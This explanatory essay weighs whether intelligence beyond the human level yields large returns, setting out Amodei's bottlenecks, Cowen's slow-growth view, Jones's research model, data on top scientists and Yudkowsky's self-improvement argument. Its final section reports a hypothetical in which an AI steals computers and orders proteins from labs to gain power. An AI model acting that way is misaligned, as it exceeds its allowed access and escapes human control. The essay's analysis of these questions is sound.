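# Are there large returns to intelligence beyond the human level?

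## The question, and the argument that other inputs become the limit

In economics, the marginal return to an input is the extra output from adding a little more of it while the other inputs stay the same. The marginal return to intelligence is how much more people or machines accomplish when the minds on a task become somewhat smarter and nothing else changes. It varies greatly between tasks. A brilliant mathematician proves theorems that a competent one never will, while a brilliant taxi driver reaches the airport at about the same time as a competent one. Until recently, nobody could observe the return to intelligence above the human range. How it behaves there has become a practical question now that AI systems outdo the best people at some kinds of work.

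Arguments about this question often conflate three ways of adding thinking: making minds smarter (quality), adding more of them (quantity) and running them faster (speed). These need not have the same effect. A thousand competent physicists might never have arrived at relativity. A mind that runs a hundred times faster than a biologist's would still have to wait overnight for a cell culture to grow. Strictly, only the effect of quality is a return to intelligence, so a firm that rents a million copies of a model no smarter than its staff learns little about that return.

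The returns also depend on what the extra intelligence produces. Smarter minds may produce more medicines, theorems or national income. They may also produce smarter minds, as when an AI improves AI, which is called cognitive reinvestment. Returns could be high for one kind of output and low for the other, since an AI might improve itself every month and still have to wait years for the result of a clinical trial.

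Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, expects large but uneven returns, which other inputs will limit at first but less so over time. Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, thinks institutions and other scarce inputs limit growth far more than a shortage of intelligence does. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of superhuman AI since the early 2000s, expects very large returns to intelligence well beyond that of the best human minds.

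### Amodei's limiting factors

Dario Amodei popularized the phrase "marginal returns to intelligence" in *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024). He imagines an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and runs as millions of copies, each at roughly ten to a hundred times human speed, which he calls a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He assumes greater intelligence, many copies and higher speed together, so his forecasts do not isolate what the greater intelligence contributes.

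Amodei rejects two extreme views of what would follow. The first is that the world would change within seconds or days, because intelligence would build on itself and solve every technical problem almost immediately. He answers that building hardware and running biological experiments take time, whoever directs them. The second is that data and social obstacles already limit the rate of progress, so better-than-human intelligence would add very little. He credits Cowen and the journalist Matthew Yglesias with raising this as a serious concern, though he doubts that they fully hold it. He replies that he can think of hundreds of problems on which a large group of very smart people would drastically speed up progress, a claim as much about the number of people as about their intelligence.

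Between the extremes he puts an analogy. An air force needs both planes and pilots, and once it runs out of planes, hiring pilots does little. Inputs that need each other in this way are complements, and the one in short supply is the bottleneck. So the thing to find out is which inputs complement intelligence and run short when intelligence is plentiful. Amodei lists five:

- The outside world moves at its own speed. Cells and animals grow at a fixed rate and experiments often have to follow one another, so a cancer cure may take some minimum time to develop.
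- Data may be missing. Particle physicists have plenty of ingenious theories and too few accelerator results to choose between them.
- Some systems are too complex or chaotic to predict. With three bodies that attract one another by gravity, small errors grow exponentially, and an enormous increase in computing power extends the forecast only slightly.
- People impose constraints through law, habit and politics. Supersonic flight works, but regulation and public fears have kept its impact small.
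- Physical laws set outright limits. Erasing a bit of information takes a minimum of energy, which restricts how much computation fits into a given space.

Amodei expects most of these constraints to loosen with time, and much of that to come from applying intelligence to them. Researchers might devise laboratory methods that get from cells in a dish what now requires live animals, build the bigger accelerator, or improve the system of clinical trials. He therefore expects other inputs to limit what intelligence can achieve heavily at first and then gradually less, with only the laws of physics remaining fixed. The key question for him is how fast this happens and in what order. He expects it to happen quickly in biology, given how few people made the great discoveries of the past.

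A footnote applies the framework to AI that improves AI. Amodei thinks this will probably happen, but will matter less than people imagine because the marginal returns to intelligence decrease. He still expects AI to keep getting smarter quickly, but expects other inputs to limit what the added intelligence achieves outside AI development. The footnote doesn't show that intelligence becomes less effective at producing more intelligence.

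By February 2026 Amodei was putting more weight on the time that firms and governments take to adopt a technology. When the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel pressed him on this in *Dario Amodei*, he described two fast exponentials, one in what the models can do and a later one in their spread through the economy. He expected them to spread faster than any earlier technology, but not instantly. His hunch was that the country of geniuses would arrive in one to three years, and that trillions of dollars in revenue might follow one or two years later, or perhaps as many as five. A large company, for example, has to clear a coding tool with its lawyers and security staff before thousands of developers can use it. The hardest case he could think of was polio, which health workers are still trying to eradicate decades after the vaccine arrived.

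Patel was unconvinced. He argued that AI ought to be easier to take on than a new employee, because it can read a company's entire message history in minutes and an employer who has vetted one copy has vetted them all. Firms take on new employees constantly, so if they do not take on AI, perhaps it cannot yet do the job. Amodei replied that big firms were adopting Anthropic's coding tool much faster than they usually adopt new products, though more slowly than start-ups were. Growth could still be very fast despite this kind of delay. *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, by the economists Moll and Imas (2026), cites Amodei as saying that AI could push economic growth to something like 10 to 15% a year.

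### Cowen's constraints

Cowen's figure is half a percentage point. In a January 2025 interview with Patel, he began with cost disease, in which sectors that cannot raise their productivity, such as barbers and string quartets, grow more expensive and take up more of the economy as other sectors improve. He estimated that government, healthcare, education and non-profit organisations make up about half of the American economy, and thought organisations that use AI well would take about thirty years to replace them.

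Patel objected that cost disease depends on a shortage of workers, whereas AI could give every barbershop, as well as Google, a thousand times as many workers. Cowen then restated the argument more generally. If production needs five inputs and one of them, intelligence, becomes abundant, the other four limit output more. Their marginal value rises, while the marginal value of additional intelligence falls.

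His example is that most of sub-Saharan Africa lacks a reliable supply of clean water, although the intelligence needed to provide one is not scarce. This shows that knowing how to do something is not enough. It is weaker evidence about minds much smarter than ours, because people can also finance, govern and maintain a water system well or badly, and nobody has yet seen how well far more capable minds would do these things.

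Patel also objected that a farmer in 2000 BC could have listed bottlenecks too, yet growth rose many times over after the Industrial Revolution. Cowen agreed, and said that he and the farmer would both have been right to expect a long wait. When Patel cited China, which grew by 10% a year for decades, Cowen replied that it had started from an income of about $200 a head. Patel then asked whether an organisation with a thousand times more people like its best employee would really grow no faster. Cowen said that numbers matter little compared with the quality of the best people and institutions, and he was not sure that doubling the world's population would noticeably change the growth rate.

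Patel noticed that this answer is hard to reconcile with the rest of Cowen's case, because if the best people are the limit, better minds should help. Cowen responds that success takes a scarce combination of traits, in which intelligence plays a minor part. He supports this by citing the weak link between IQ and wages.

*Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow* (Cowen, 2025) argued that if AI multiplies good ideas for drugs by ten, the rate at which the American regulator approves drugs becomes the constraint. Cowen also borrowed the O-ring model, in which the worst performer sets the level of the whole. He argued that where people and AI work together, the worst performer will soon be the person, and most of the AI's extra ability will be wasted. He called the half point "very much a guess".

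In May 2026, *Top economist Tyler Cowen on the biggest problem of the AI age* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported that Cowen still expected AI to lift American growth from 2% to 2.5%, with 40 to 50% of the economy very slow to adjust. He explains the estimate most fully in Sana's podcast interview, *Tyler Cowen*. He argues that a gain of that size is possible because better software and inventory management raised American productivity growth by about half a percentage point between 1995 and 1998. He grants that AI is far better than the software of the 1990s, but says that adoption is the limit and "the quality of AI is not the bottleneck". He would raise his estimate at once if he saw inefficient institutions working hard to integrate AI.

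The estimate rests on one historical comparison and a judgment about institutions, and hardly depends on how smart the machines become. It also seems too small to match the change Cowen describes. An economy that grows at 2.5% rather than 2% is only about 22% larger after forty years, yet he expects people to look back on two completely different worlds. He explains the mismatch by arguing that growth statistics miss some gains. For example, a cure for pancreatic cancer takes the price of a cure from infinite to finite, and the statistics have no good way to measure that. Moll and Imas, who also believe in bottlenecks and are very optimistic about the technology, suggest growth of 4 to 5% a year as a more reasonable baseline, which would roughly double incomes in fifteen years.

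Cowen makes an exception to diminishing returns for sciences that need no experiments. He told Sana that these would be "pretty uncapped", and that AI would probably solve many of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics. He was doubtful about the effect on living standards, because a theorem does little to raise them until someone turns it into a product and gets it past tests, regulators and public distrust.

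### Jones's model of research

How tightly a bottleneck binds depends on how far one input can make up for another. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, puts a number on it. Jones, an economist at Northwestern University, treats research as a collection of tasks. People do some of them and machines do the rest, where "machines" covers telescopes and centrifuges as well as AI. The rate of progress is proportional to an average of the output on all the tasks:

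rate of progress ∝ [average of (output on each task)^θ]^(1/θ)

The parameter θ (theta) sets the type of average. At θ = 1 it is the ordinary mean, so high output on one task can make up for low output on another. At θ = −1 it is the harmonic mean, in which low values dominate. If two equally important tasks both start at an output of 1 and one improves without limit, the ordinary mean also grows without limit, but the harmonic mean only approaches 2. As θ falls further, the average approaches the output of the slowest task.

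Jones works through the case of θ = −1 for a laboratory with a fixed budget, of which machines take one third. If the machines become λ times better at the tasks they already do, progress speeds up by a factor of

1 / (2/3 + 1/(3√λ))²

The 2/3 represents the work that people do, which better machines don't change. Machines ten times better therefore raise the rate of progress about 1.7 times, machines a hundred times better about 2.0 times, and infinitely good machines 2.25 times. In the infinite case, machine work costs nothing, so the laboratory spends its whole budget on people instead of two thirds of it, and gets 1.5 times as much human work done. The machine tasks also no longer lower the average, which gives another factor of 1.5, and 1.5 × 1.5 is 2.25.

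The ceiling rises when AI also takes over tasks from people. If infinitely capable machines absorb 25% of the human tasks, the 2/3 shrinks to 1/2 and the ceiling is 4 times. At 90% it shrinks to 1/15 and the ceiling is 225 times. Jones's general formula, with machines doing half of all tasks at the start, fills in the cases between:

| Machines' productivity | AI takes over no human tasks | 25% of them | 90% of them |
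|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 1 | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| 10 times better | 1.7 | 2.5 | 14 |
| 100 times better | 2.0 | 3.4 | 59 |
| Infinitely better | 2.25 | 4 | 225 |

Improving the machines from ten times better to a hundred times better speeds up progress by about a fifth in the first column and more than fourfold in the last. In this model, the return to intelligence depends on how much of the work AI can do. However clever AI is, it can't speed up progress tenfold until it does about half of what human researchers do now. Jones takes a tenfold acceleration as the mark of a transformation on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. He expects enormous gains in pure mathematics and software, where nearly all the work is thinking, and perhaps modest ones in drug development and particle physics.

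The figures in the first column may even be too high, because they assume every research machine improves. If AI does only half of the machine tasks, and microscopes and accelerators stay as they are, infinite intelligence speeds up progress by a factor of 1.44.

### How far to trust the model

Much depends on θ. Jones takes the value of −1 from earlier work with Mohammad Ahmadpoor on hundreds of scientific and technological fields, where the estimated θ was negative in every field and close to −1 in the median field. Jones notes in a footnote that those estimates use differences between people, and holds that the same principles apply to machines. That may be true, but researchers differ from one another within a fairly narrow range, and the table extrapolates to an input a hundred or infinitely many times better.

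His second argument does involve machines. A computer takes a minute to invert a matrix that would take him a lifetime by hand, but economics has not sped up to match. Charles I. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, makes the same observation and adds that people must still decide which matrix to invert. This is good evidence about machines with one narrow skill. A machine that could also choose the matrix would take over a human task and belong in a different column of the table.

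The model also separates quality from quantity poorly. A machine's productivity and its price enter the equations only as a ratio, so doubling an AI's productivity at a task has exactly the same effect as halving its price. That is reasonable for routine work, but much less so for the hardest steps in research. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, makes this objection to an older growth model with the same feature. That model implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. Benjamin Jones's model partly avoids this absurd result because its machines cannot do every task, but enough weak machines still equal a strong one on the tasks they can do.

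The most serious difficulty is that Jones keeps the list of tasks fixed, while a good scientist often saves time by seeing that an experiment is unnecessary or that a cheaper one would settle the matter. Such an insight can enter the model only as automation, as though a machine had taken over the experiment and now did it at no cost. For simplicity, Jones sets the share of automated tasks and the quality of the machines separately, though he notes that in a fuller model better machines would take over more tasks. Amodei claims that intelligence finds ways around its limits, which amounts to claiming that the two are linked and that smarter machines move research down the table and to the right at the same time. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) makes a similar objection to growth models of this family, arguing that there is an intense incentive to aim innovation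 at exactly the tasks that hold everything up, and that parameters estimated from the past forty years may no longer hold with AI.

None of this removes the bottlenecks. In a San Francisco Fed talk in April 2026 (*Benjamin F. Jones*, 2026), Jones described an AI system that proposed ten times as many stable materials as scientists had known before. Somebody still has to find out which of them are useful. But the figure of 2.25 applies only if machines become infinitely good at the jobs they do now and never learn another.

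### From the laboratory to the economy

Faster research in some fields need not mean faster growth overall. Jones describes a double bottleneck, in which slow tasks hold back each field and slow fields hold back the economy, because people still need what those fields provide. Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, apply a similar idea to the whole economy, which they model as a physical sector and an intelligence sector that directs it. If the two are complements, the returns to intelligence saturate however fast AI grows, because even perfect instructions can only bring a given stock of trucks, classrooms and hospital beds up to its physical limit. Output can keep rising if they are substitutes. The baseline model assumes they are complements, and takes the degree of complementarity from estimates for capital and labour in manufacturing,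 so the saturation result depends on that assumption and not on measurements of AI.

For cognitive reinvestment, the answer matters most in AI research, where the evidence is unsettled. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) names human labour, computing power and data as inputs that could each become the bottleneck. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates how easily AI companies can replace computing power with researchers' thinking, on a scale where values above 1 mean easily and values near 0 mean hardly at all. One specification gives 2.58. Another, which allows for the growing size of experiments on leading models, gives −0.10, in effect zero. Both use the same 27 observations, so whether the estimates suggest that smarter researchers could do without more computers depends on the specification.

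Tadepalli asks when AI progress would accelerate with no added computers or people. He finds that AI must take over research tasks fast enough and get more research out of each unit of computing power fast enough, and that neither can substitute for the other. With recent data, progress accelerates in 49% of his simulations. He leaves out the computing power that experiments and training require, so the true chance is lower if the estimate near zero is right.

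## The most productive human scientists

Scientists with similar training and equipment differ enormously in how much they discover. If intelligence explains these differences, they are some evidence of what smarter researchers could do with existing laboratories.

### Discovery in biology

Amodei, who worked in biology before AI, estimates that about one major discovery a year drives more than half of progress in biology. Most of these discoveries are tools for measuring or altering living things, such as CRISPR, which lets biologists edit genes. He thinks they could come ten times as often "if there were a lot more talented, creative researchers". That phrase combines the number of researchers with their ability, though he also writes that hundreds of such discoveries remain for smarter scientists to make.

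He sees three signs that these discoveries depend on intelligence. A tiny number of researchers make them, often the same people repeatedly, which suggests skill more than random search. Many could have been made years earlier: biologists had known of CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realize they could use it for general gene editing. And the successful projects were often small, or afterthoughts that nobody expected much from, so ingenuity seems to have mattered more than money.

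Amodei predicts from this that powerful AI will deliver the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years. Many of the discoveries do not depend on one another, so researchers could pursue them in parallel. He limits his prediction to a tenfold acceleration because experiments take time and some must follow others. He is more open to a thousand years of progress in ten years than to a hundred years in one, though the rate is the same. He thinks AI can run many projects side by side but cannot shorten any single chain of experiments below some minimum.

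Amodei forecasts that biology will progress ten times as fast, but a tenfold rise in major discoveries would not be enough on its own. If major discoveries drive half of all progress and the other half continues at its old pace, biology would progress only 5.5 times as fast. He reaches the tenfold figure by assuming that most other advances follow from the major ones. He expects even clinical trials to speed up, since much of the delay comes from measuring the effects of drugs that barely work.

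The CRISPR delay is weaker evidence than it looks. Biologists noticed the repeated DNA sequences in 1987, but didn't show that they belonged to a bacterial immune system until 2007, and needed further experiments to learn how that system cuts DNA. A much cleverer biologist in 1990 might have looked for these facts sooner, but could not have deduced them. Amodei also mentions discoveries, such as mRNA vaccines, that were delayed because other scientists would not support them. In those cases somebody already had the idea but lacked support, which fits Cowen's view better than Amodei's.

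### How a few people come to produce so much

The blog post *William Shockley on what makes a person who publishes a lot* describes a 1957 study by Shockley, who shared a Nobel Prize for the transistor. He counted researchers' papers and patents at several laboratories and university departments and found that a few people accounted for a large share of the total. Most researchers produced little, while the best produced ten or more times the average.

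Shockley suggested that publishing a paper means clearing a series of hurdles. A researcher has to think of a good problem, work on it, recognise a worthwhile result, know when to stop and write it up, write adequately, learn from criticism, submit the paper, and persist with whatever changes the journal wants. If p₁ is the chance of clearing the first hurdle, p₂ the chance of clearing the next, and so on, then

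rate of output ∝ p₁ × p₂ × … × p₈

Someone who is 50% better than average at each of the eight steps therefore produces about 26 times as much (1.5⁸), without being extraordinary at any of them. The multiplication also explains why the distribution of output has a long tail of very productive people. The logarithm of output is a sum of eight terms, and sums of many independent quantities tend to follow a bell curve, so output itself is lognormal.

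Suppose extra intelligence makes a researcher 50% better at only one step, choosing the problem. A researcher who is average at everything else goes from 1 unit of output to 1.5. A researcher who is already 50% better at the other seven steps goes from about 17 units to about 26, so the same improvement adds about 17 times as much output.

The model also has a ceiling, because a chance cannot exceed 1. Someone who clears each of the eight hurdles half the time finishes one project in 256. If that person became perfect at four of them, the rate would rise to one in 16, and the other four would then set the limit, as the remaining steps do in Jones's model of research. But Shockley counted papers, and a paper on relativity counts the same as a routine measurement. The ceiling applies to how often a scientist finishes a project, and the importance of a much smarter scientist's work could keep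 rising.

### Test scores and later research

To tell how much of the skew in output comes from intelligence, researchers need a measure of scientists' ability from before their careers began, as well as data on their output.

The psychologist Julian Stanley founded the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth in 1971 to follow talented children through their lives. *Developmental Histories Facilitating the Emergence of Creative Scientific Expertise* describes the study's five groups, which include more than 5,000 people. The study selected four of the groups using children's scores at age 12 or 13 on the SAT, an American test meant for students about to apply to university. Ordinary school tests are too easy to separate the best child in a hundred from the best in ten thousand, but the SAT is hard enough to do so.

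Vanderbilt University (2014) reported on members who had scored in the top 1 in 10,000. By age 38, 44% of them (142 people) had doctorates, including medical and law degrees. Together they had published 392 refereed papers in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. The result was similar in a separate group of 259 people who had met the same standard in a Duke University talent search. By age 40, according to Medical Xpress (2016), 37% of them had doctorates, 9% had at least one patent and 7.5% were tenured professors.

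These rates are very high, and they are not the same for everyone above some threshold. Within the top 1%, people with higher scores at age 12 or 13 went on to earn more doctorates and patents, and to publish more, than people with lower scores.

The International Mathematical Olympiad gives a finer measure. Each year, school students from around the world attempt six hard problems for up to 42 points. In *Invisible Geniuses*, Agarwal and Gaule (2020) followed all 4,710 people who competed between 1981 and 2000. After controlling for country and year, they found that each extra point was associated with 2.6% more mathematics papers, 4.3% more citations and a one percentage point higher chance of earning a doctorate in mathematics. Ten extra points, a little less than one standard deviation, would therefore be associated with about 30% more papers and 50% more citations. Points on the hardest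 problems best predicted later success.

The gap is far wider for the rarest achievements. Gold medallists with a doctorate in mathematics were fifty times as likely to win a Fields Medal, the best-known prize in the subject, as people with doctorates from the ten leading departments. Only about nine of the contestants (0.2%) ever won one, so this comparison rests on very few people. Prizes also exaggerate differences in output. At most four people receive the Fields Medal every four years, and that limit would stay the same even if every mathematician became smarter.

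Scientific output also depends on things other than ability. Contestants from low-income countries later published 34% fewer papers, and received 56% fewer citations, than contestants from rich countries with the same score. Agarwal and Gaule cannot tell how much of this gap is due to worse universities, lack of money or different ambitions.

Mathematics may be a special case. Agarwal, Gaule and Jiang (2024), in *Finding Young Einsteins*, matched medallists from five science Olympiads to the winners of 126 major prizes between 2010 and 2023. One in 56 gold medallists in mathematics had won such a prize, compared with one in 862 Caltech graduates, the highest rate among the ten universities they examined. But they found only one prize winner who had competed in the chemistry Olympiad, and none from the biology Olympiad.

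This is a problem for an argument about biology. Perhaps ability matters less in laboratory sciences because success there depends so much on equipment, money and luck. Agarwal and colleagues doubt this, because mathematics contestants also won eleven prizes in other fields, more than physics contestants won in all fields together. They suggest that mathematics problems may better test the abilities scientists need, or that the mathematics contest draws on a larger pool of students. The biology Olympiad also began only in 1990, so its medallists have had less time to win prizes.

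### Ability and wages

Cowen thinks intelligence plays only a minor part in success. He cites the returns to IQ in wages, which he told Patel are "amazingly low". He thinks very successful people rate about nine out of ten on eight or nine different traits, and eleven and a half on one.

This is close to Shockley's model, although Cowen draws a different lesson from it. In a product of eight or nine factors, each factor can look unimportant on average but matter a great deal for someone who has the others. Patel replied that AIs will have the other traits too, since they will work around the clock and be more conscientious than any person. Cowen agreed that they would be smart and conscientious but kept his low growth forecast.

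Cowen's claim about wages is easier to test. Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol (2023), in *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners*, compared the wages of 59,000 Swedish men with their scores on the army's cognitive test for conscripts. The relationship was strong overall, which contradicts Cowen's claim in its general form. Above about €60,000 a year, however, average ability levelled off at one standard deviation above the mean, higher than roughly 84% of people. The top 1% of earners scored slightly lower than the men who earned just less. The researchers suspect that luck and social background decide who gets the very highest wages. The University of Amsterdam (2023) noted that the findings may not apply to women, other countries or other kinds of ability.

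Earnings could keep rising with ability despite the plateau. Keuschnigg and his colleagues measured how able the highest earners are, but the return to ability depends on how much the most able people earn. If many men with moderate scores reach the top through luck or connections, average ability can level off among the highest earners even though a higher score improves everyone's chance of joining them.

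*On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation* (Terviö 2023), a preliminary paper, used similar army records for more than 300,000 men in Finland to examine the relationship in both directions, and found no plateau in either. Average ability rose faster near the top of the earnings distribution, and average earnings rose faster near the top of the ability distribution. The Finnish and Swedish curves are very similar below the top tenth of earners, and Terviö could not explain why they differ above it. Until someone does, the Swedish plateau is weak evidence for a general claim about very able people.

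Even a real plateau in wages would be poor evidence about science, because scientists' pay does not closely reflect what they discover. Shockley observed that a laboratory might pay its best researcher 50 to 100% more than the average for ten times the output. Scientists also capture little of the value they create, since anyone can use a published theorem. A gifted student who chooses mathematics over banking will probably earn less, and so count in wage data as evidence that ability does not raise earnings.

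Counting inventions avoids some of these problems. Terviö cites Finnish research in which about 7% of the men with the highest score on a test of visual and spatial reasoning became inventors, compared with less than 1% of those who scored below the median.

### How much of the skew comes from ability

A skewed distribution can arise even among people of identical ability. Early success brings jobs, grants and good students, which make further success more likely. Derek de Solla Price called this process cumulative advantage in *A General Theory of Bibliometric and Other Cumulative Advantage Processes*, and modelled it with an urn that holds one red ball and one black ball. Drawing red counts as a success and adds another red ball to the urn. The chance of success is therefore 1/2 at first, 2/3 after one success and 3/4 after two. If everyone keeps drawing until their first failure, half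 never succeed, while one in ten succeeds at least nine times and one in a hundred at least 99 times.

When the same few people make discovery after discovery, as Amodei observes, skill is only one possible explanation. Cumulative advantage in science is another, but it cannot explain why test scores predict success when people took the tests before publishing anything. A medal might start the process by getting its winner into a better university. Agarwal and Gaule tested this by comparing contestants who narrowly reached the score for a higher medal with those who narrowly missed it, and found no sign that the higher medal made a doctorate more likely. Ability therefore seems to matter in its own right, at least for entering research. Later, fame and funding may still turn a modest difference in ability into a huge difference in output, in which case the skew in output overstates how much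 ability contributes.

It is also unclear how much science would lose without its most productive scientists. Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace independently arrived at natural selection, and Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz independently developed calculus. In 2012 Virginijus Šikšnys's group in Vilnius showed that a CRISPR protein could be directed to cut DNA at a chosen place. Jennifer Doudna and Emmanuelle Charpentier showed this independently and won the Nobel Prize for it. When a rival is only months behind, the winner brings the discovery forward by only a few months but receives nearly all the credit. Near ties also suggest that the discovery could not have been made decades earlier, because some of the necessary facts had only recently become known.

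But the rivals in these stories were exceptional as well. Wallace's work shows that biology did not depend on Darwin for the idea of natural selection, but not whether an average naturalist would have had it. If every naturalist had been more able, somebody might have had it sooner. Agarwal and Gaule argue that other mathematicians cannot easily replace the work that talented people from poor countries never get to do. But their data compare individuals and don't measure the effect on the total amount of mathematics produced. They also cite research that found that Soviet mathematicians who moved to the United States after 1991 displaced some Americans.

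The tests also don't isolate intelligence from the other factors in Shockley's product. An Olympiad score reflects both practice and talent, and Agarwal and Gaule take no position on how much each contributes. A teenager who has trained for years has already shown the persistence that research requires, so some of the apparent return to intelligence may be a return to persistence. This matters more for measuring the return to intelligence alone than for forecasting the effects of AI if, as Patel expects, the machines have both.

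### Beyond the human range

Even if ability causes much of the difference between scientists, the trend among people could flatten or steepen beyond the human range. Test scores give little help here because they mostly rank people. A score in the top 1 in 10,000 means that few others do as well, but it doesn't measure how much better the person thinks. Extending Agarwal and Gaule's fitted line by another hundred points would predict thirteen times as many papers, but the contest's maximum score is 42, and nobody knows what a score of 142 would mean.

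The returns might flatten if outstanding scientists were common. A star biologist can usually get the best microscopes, the best students and enough patients for a trial, because few others can compete for them. If every biologist were as good, most would have to wait. The output of today's stars is therefore a poor guide to what a million equally able researchers would achieve sharing the same equipment.

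On the other hand, some problems may be too hard for any human. The best scientist who ever lived would fail to solve such a problem, as would an average one, so the return to intelligence would look like zero until some mind was good enough to solve it. The Olympiad results may show a similar pattern within the human range, since the highest scorers write modestly more papers than lower scorers but are much more likely to win a Fields Medal.

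## Game-playing machines and Yudkowsky's argument

Yudkowsky has used evolution and computer science to try to work out what a mind above the human range would achieve, which the careers of scientists cannot show. Chess and Go provide more direct evidence, because machines passed the best human players years ago and kept improving.

### Cognitive reinvestment and the factor k

In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine smarter than any person could design a still smarter one, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) asked whether the returns from using intelligence to increase intelligence are high enough for that. People have used their discoveries to build tools and laboratories, but never to make their brains larger or faster. An AI could use its gains to add more computers or improve the algorithms it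 thinks with.

He describes the possibilities with a number from nuclear physics. In a pile of uranium, a neutron can split an atom and release more neutrons. The multiplication factor k is the average number of new neutrons that one neutron produces in this way. In an AI, k would be the amount of further improvement that one unit of improvement makes possible. If k is below 1 and stays constant, an initial improvement of 1 eventually leads to a total of

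1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1/(1 − k)

The total is 2 when k is 0.5, and 10 when k is 0.9. At 1 or above, the sum has no limit.

The time each round takes also matters. The first pile, built in Chicago in 1942, had a k of 1.0006, and its output doubled every two minutes. Output grew that slowly only because about 0.6% of the neutrons emerge after a delay. With the same k and no delay, it would have doubled every tenth of a second. An AI that rewrites its own software can reinvest its gains almost at once, while one that needs a new chip factory has to wait years.

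Yudkowsky sketches a future for each range of k. If k is below 1, the result is an "intelligence fizzle". Each equal step forward takes exponentially more thought, because the number of possible solutions is vast and people have already found the easy ones. Engineers might build an AI as able as John von Neumann, often described as the cleverest person of his time, but it would achieve less than he did because fewer easy discoveries remain. Running more copies would bring only logarithmic gains. If each doubling of their number adds the same fixed amount, a million copies add only about twenty such amounts, which might not cover the cost of running them.

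If k is slightly above 1, AI speeds up economic growth gradually, with many AIs each contributing a little and none pulling far ahead. Yudkowsky attributes roughly this view to Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, who has predicted a world economy with a doubling time of between a month and a year.

Yudkowsky expects a k far above 1, with short delays. In his example, one AI improves its software, rents or steals more computers, and becomes able to predict how proteins fold. It then emails DNA sequences to laboratories that make proteins to order and uses the proteins to build molecular factories. Amodei, by contrast, expects the returns to self-improvement to decrease.

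One step in this story happened in 2020, when DeepMind's AlphaFold accurately predicted the structures of most test proteins. Molecular factories did not follow. AlphaFold is a narrow program, so this does not refute a claim about a general superintelligence. But AlphaFold learned from structures that experimenters had spent decades measuring, and protein folding turned out to be a smaller part of building such factories than it is in the story.

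The millions of von Neumanns are a case of quantity, which Yudkowsky thinks matters least. He expects more from larger or faster minds, and most from better-designed ones, since no number of chimpanzees could do a physicist's work. He also cites a 1999 chess game in which Garry Kasparov played a team of more than fifty thousand people who voted on moves over the internet. The team played far better than its best members could have alone, but Kasparov won after four months. Yudkowsky later learned that Kasparov had been reading the team's online discussions, and conceded that this weakens the evidence substantially.

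### What evolution achieved

Yudkowsky's main evidence for high returns comes from human ancestry. If each improvement to the brain had been much harder than the last, evolution should have slowed down. He puts about 3.2 million years between *Australopithecus* and *Homo erectus*, and only 1.8 million between *Homo erectus* and modern humans.

These intervals are weak evidence by themselves, because nobody knows how much mental ability increased in each. Natural selection may also have acted more strongly on brains in the later one. Yudkowsky replies that stronger selection could not have offset steeply falling returns. A mutation that raises its bearers' fitness by a small fraction *s* has a chance of about 2*s* of spreading through the whole population. A mutation with a 3% advantage therefore spreads about 6% of the time, and takes around 875 generations to do so in a population of half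 a million. If the advantage fell to 0.03%, the chance would fall to 0.06% and the time would rise to about 87,500 generations, so improvement would almost stop.

He finds another clue in the size of the human brain, which uses about 20% of the body's energy. If additional thinking were of little use, a mutation that let the brain do the same thinking with fewer cells should have led to smaller brains, just as a household with enough light uses less electricity after switching to efficient bulbs. Instead, human brains grew to about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, so more thinking must still have been worth the energy it used.

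But in evolution, the worth of extra intelligence is measured in surviving descendants. A slightly cleverer ancestor might have gained a great deal by outwitting rivals, a benefit that a slightly cleverer chemist doesn't get. Language also complicates the comparison, because people reached the Moon by using it to share and accumulate knowledge among millions, and a species can acquire language only once. Yudkowsky answers that a species as young as ours has probably not passed every threshold of this kind. That seems reasonable, but it is a judgment about gains nobody has observed.

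The fossil evidence also covers intelligence only up to the human level. Yudkowsky argues that there is no reason for intelligence to become much harder to improve at exactly that point. His argument makes a sudden barrier there unlikely, but it does not establish that k is above 1 for an AI. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that predictions of rapid self-improvement rest on growth assumptions with too little support.

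### Ways around a bottleneck

The Chicago physicists controlled their pile with rods that absorbed neutrons. Yudkowsky points out that a capable agent, unlike a pile of uranium bricks, looks for a way around any obstacle. This is his answer to the bottleneck argument, and it has become more important to his position over time. In 2025 he and Nate Soares, a colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. As *Contra Collier on IABIED* explains, the book's case does not depend on an intelligence explosion, and the AIs in its main scenario cannot improve themselves much. Their power has to come from what intelligence achieves in the outside world, where experiments take time.

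The book's online supplement, *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, accepts that experiments would become the bottleneck for a very fast mind, but argues that thinking can replace some of them. A better scientist might spot unnecessary tests, find quicker ones, or run many unreliable tests at once and untangle the results. Sometimes an engineer can skip the test and build a device that works whichever theory is true.

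Scientists already do all of these things, so the open question is how much time they save. The supplement cites the Human Genome Project, which finished two years early and $300 million under its $3 billion budget. Researchers mapped most of the genome in the last two years, using improved methods. This is a good example of people speeding up a slow step, but the project still took about thirteen years. The supplement also cites general relativity, which explained a known irregularity in Mercury's orbit before astronomers tested the theory during the 1919 eclipse. Einstein made good use of old data by reasoning, but astronomers had spent decades collecting them.

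In 2013 Yudkowsky accepted that instruments seem to limit particle physics and astronomy. He wrote that doubling the speed of every astronomer might only make them twice as frustrated about telescope time. But he thought most fields were different, because most laboratories close at night, and somebody would keep the equipment running if it were the limit. This argument works better for microscopes than for cell cultures, which keep growing overnight when nobody is there.

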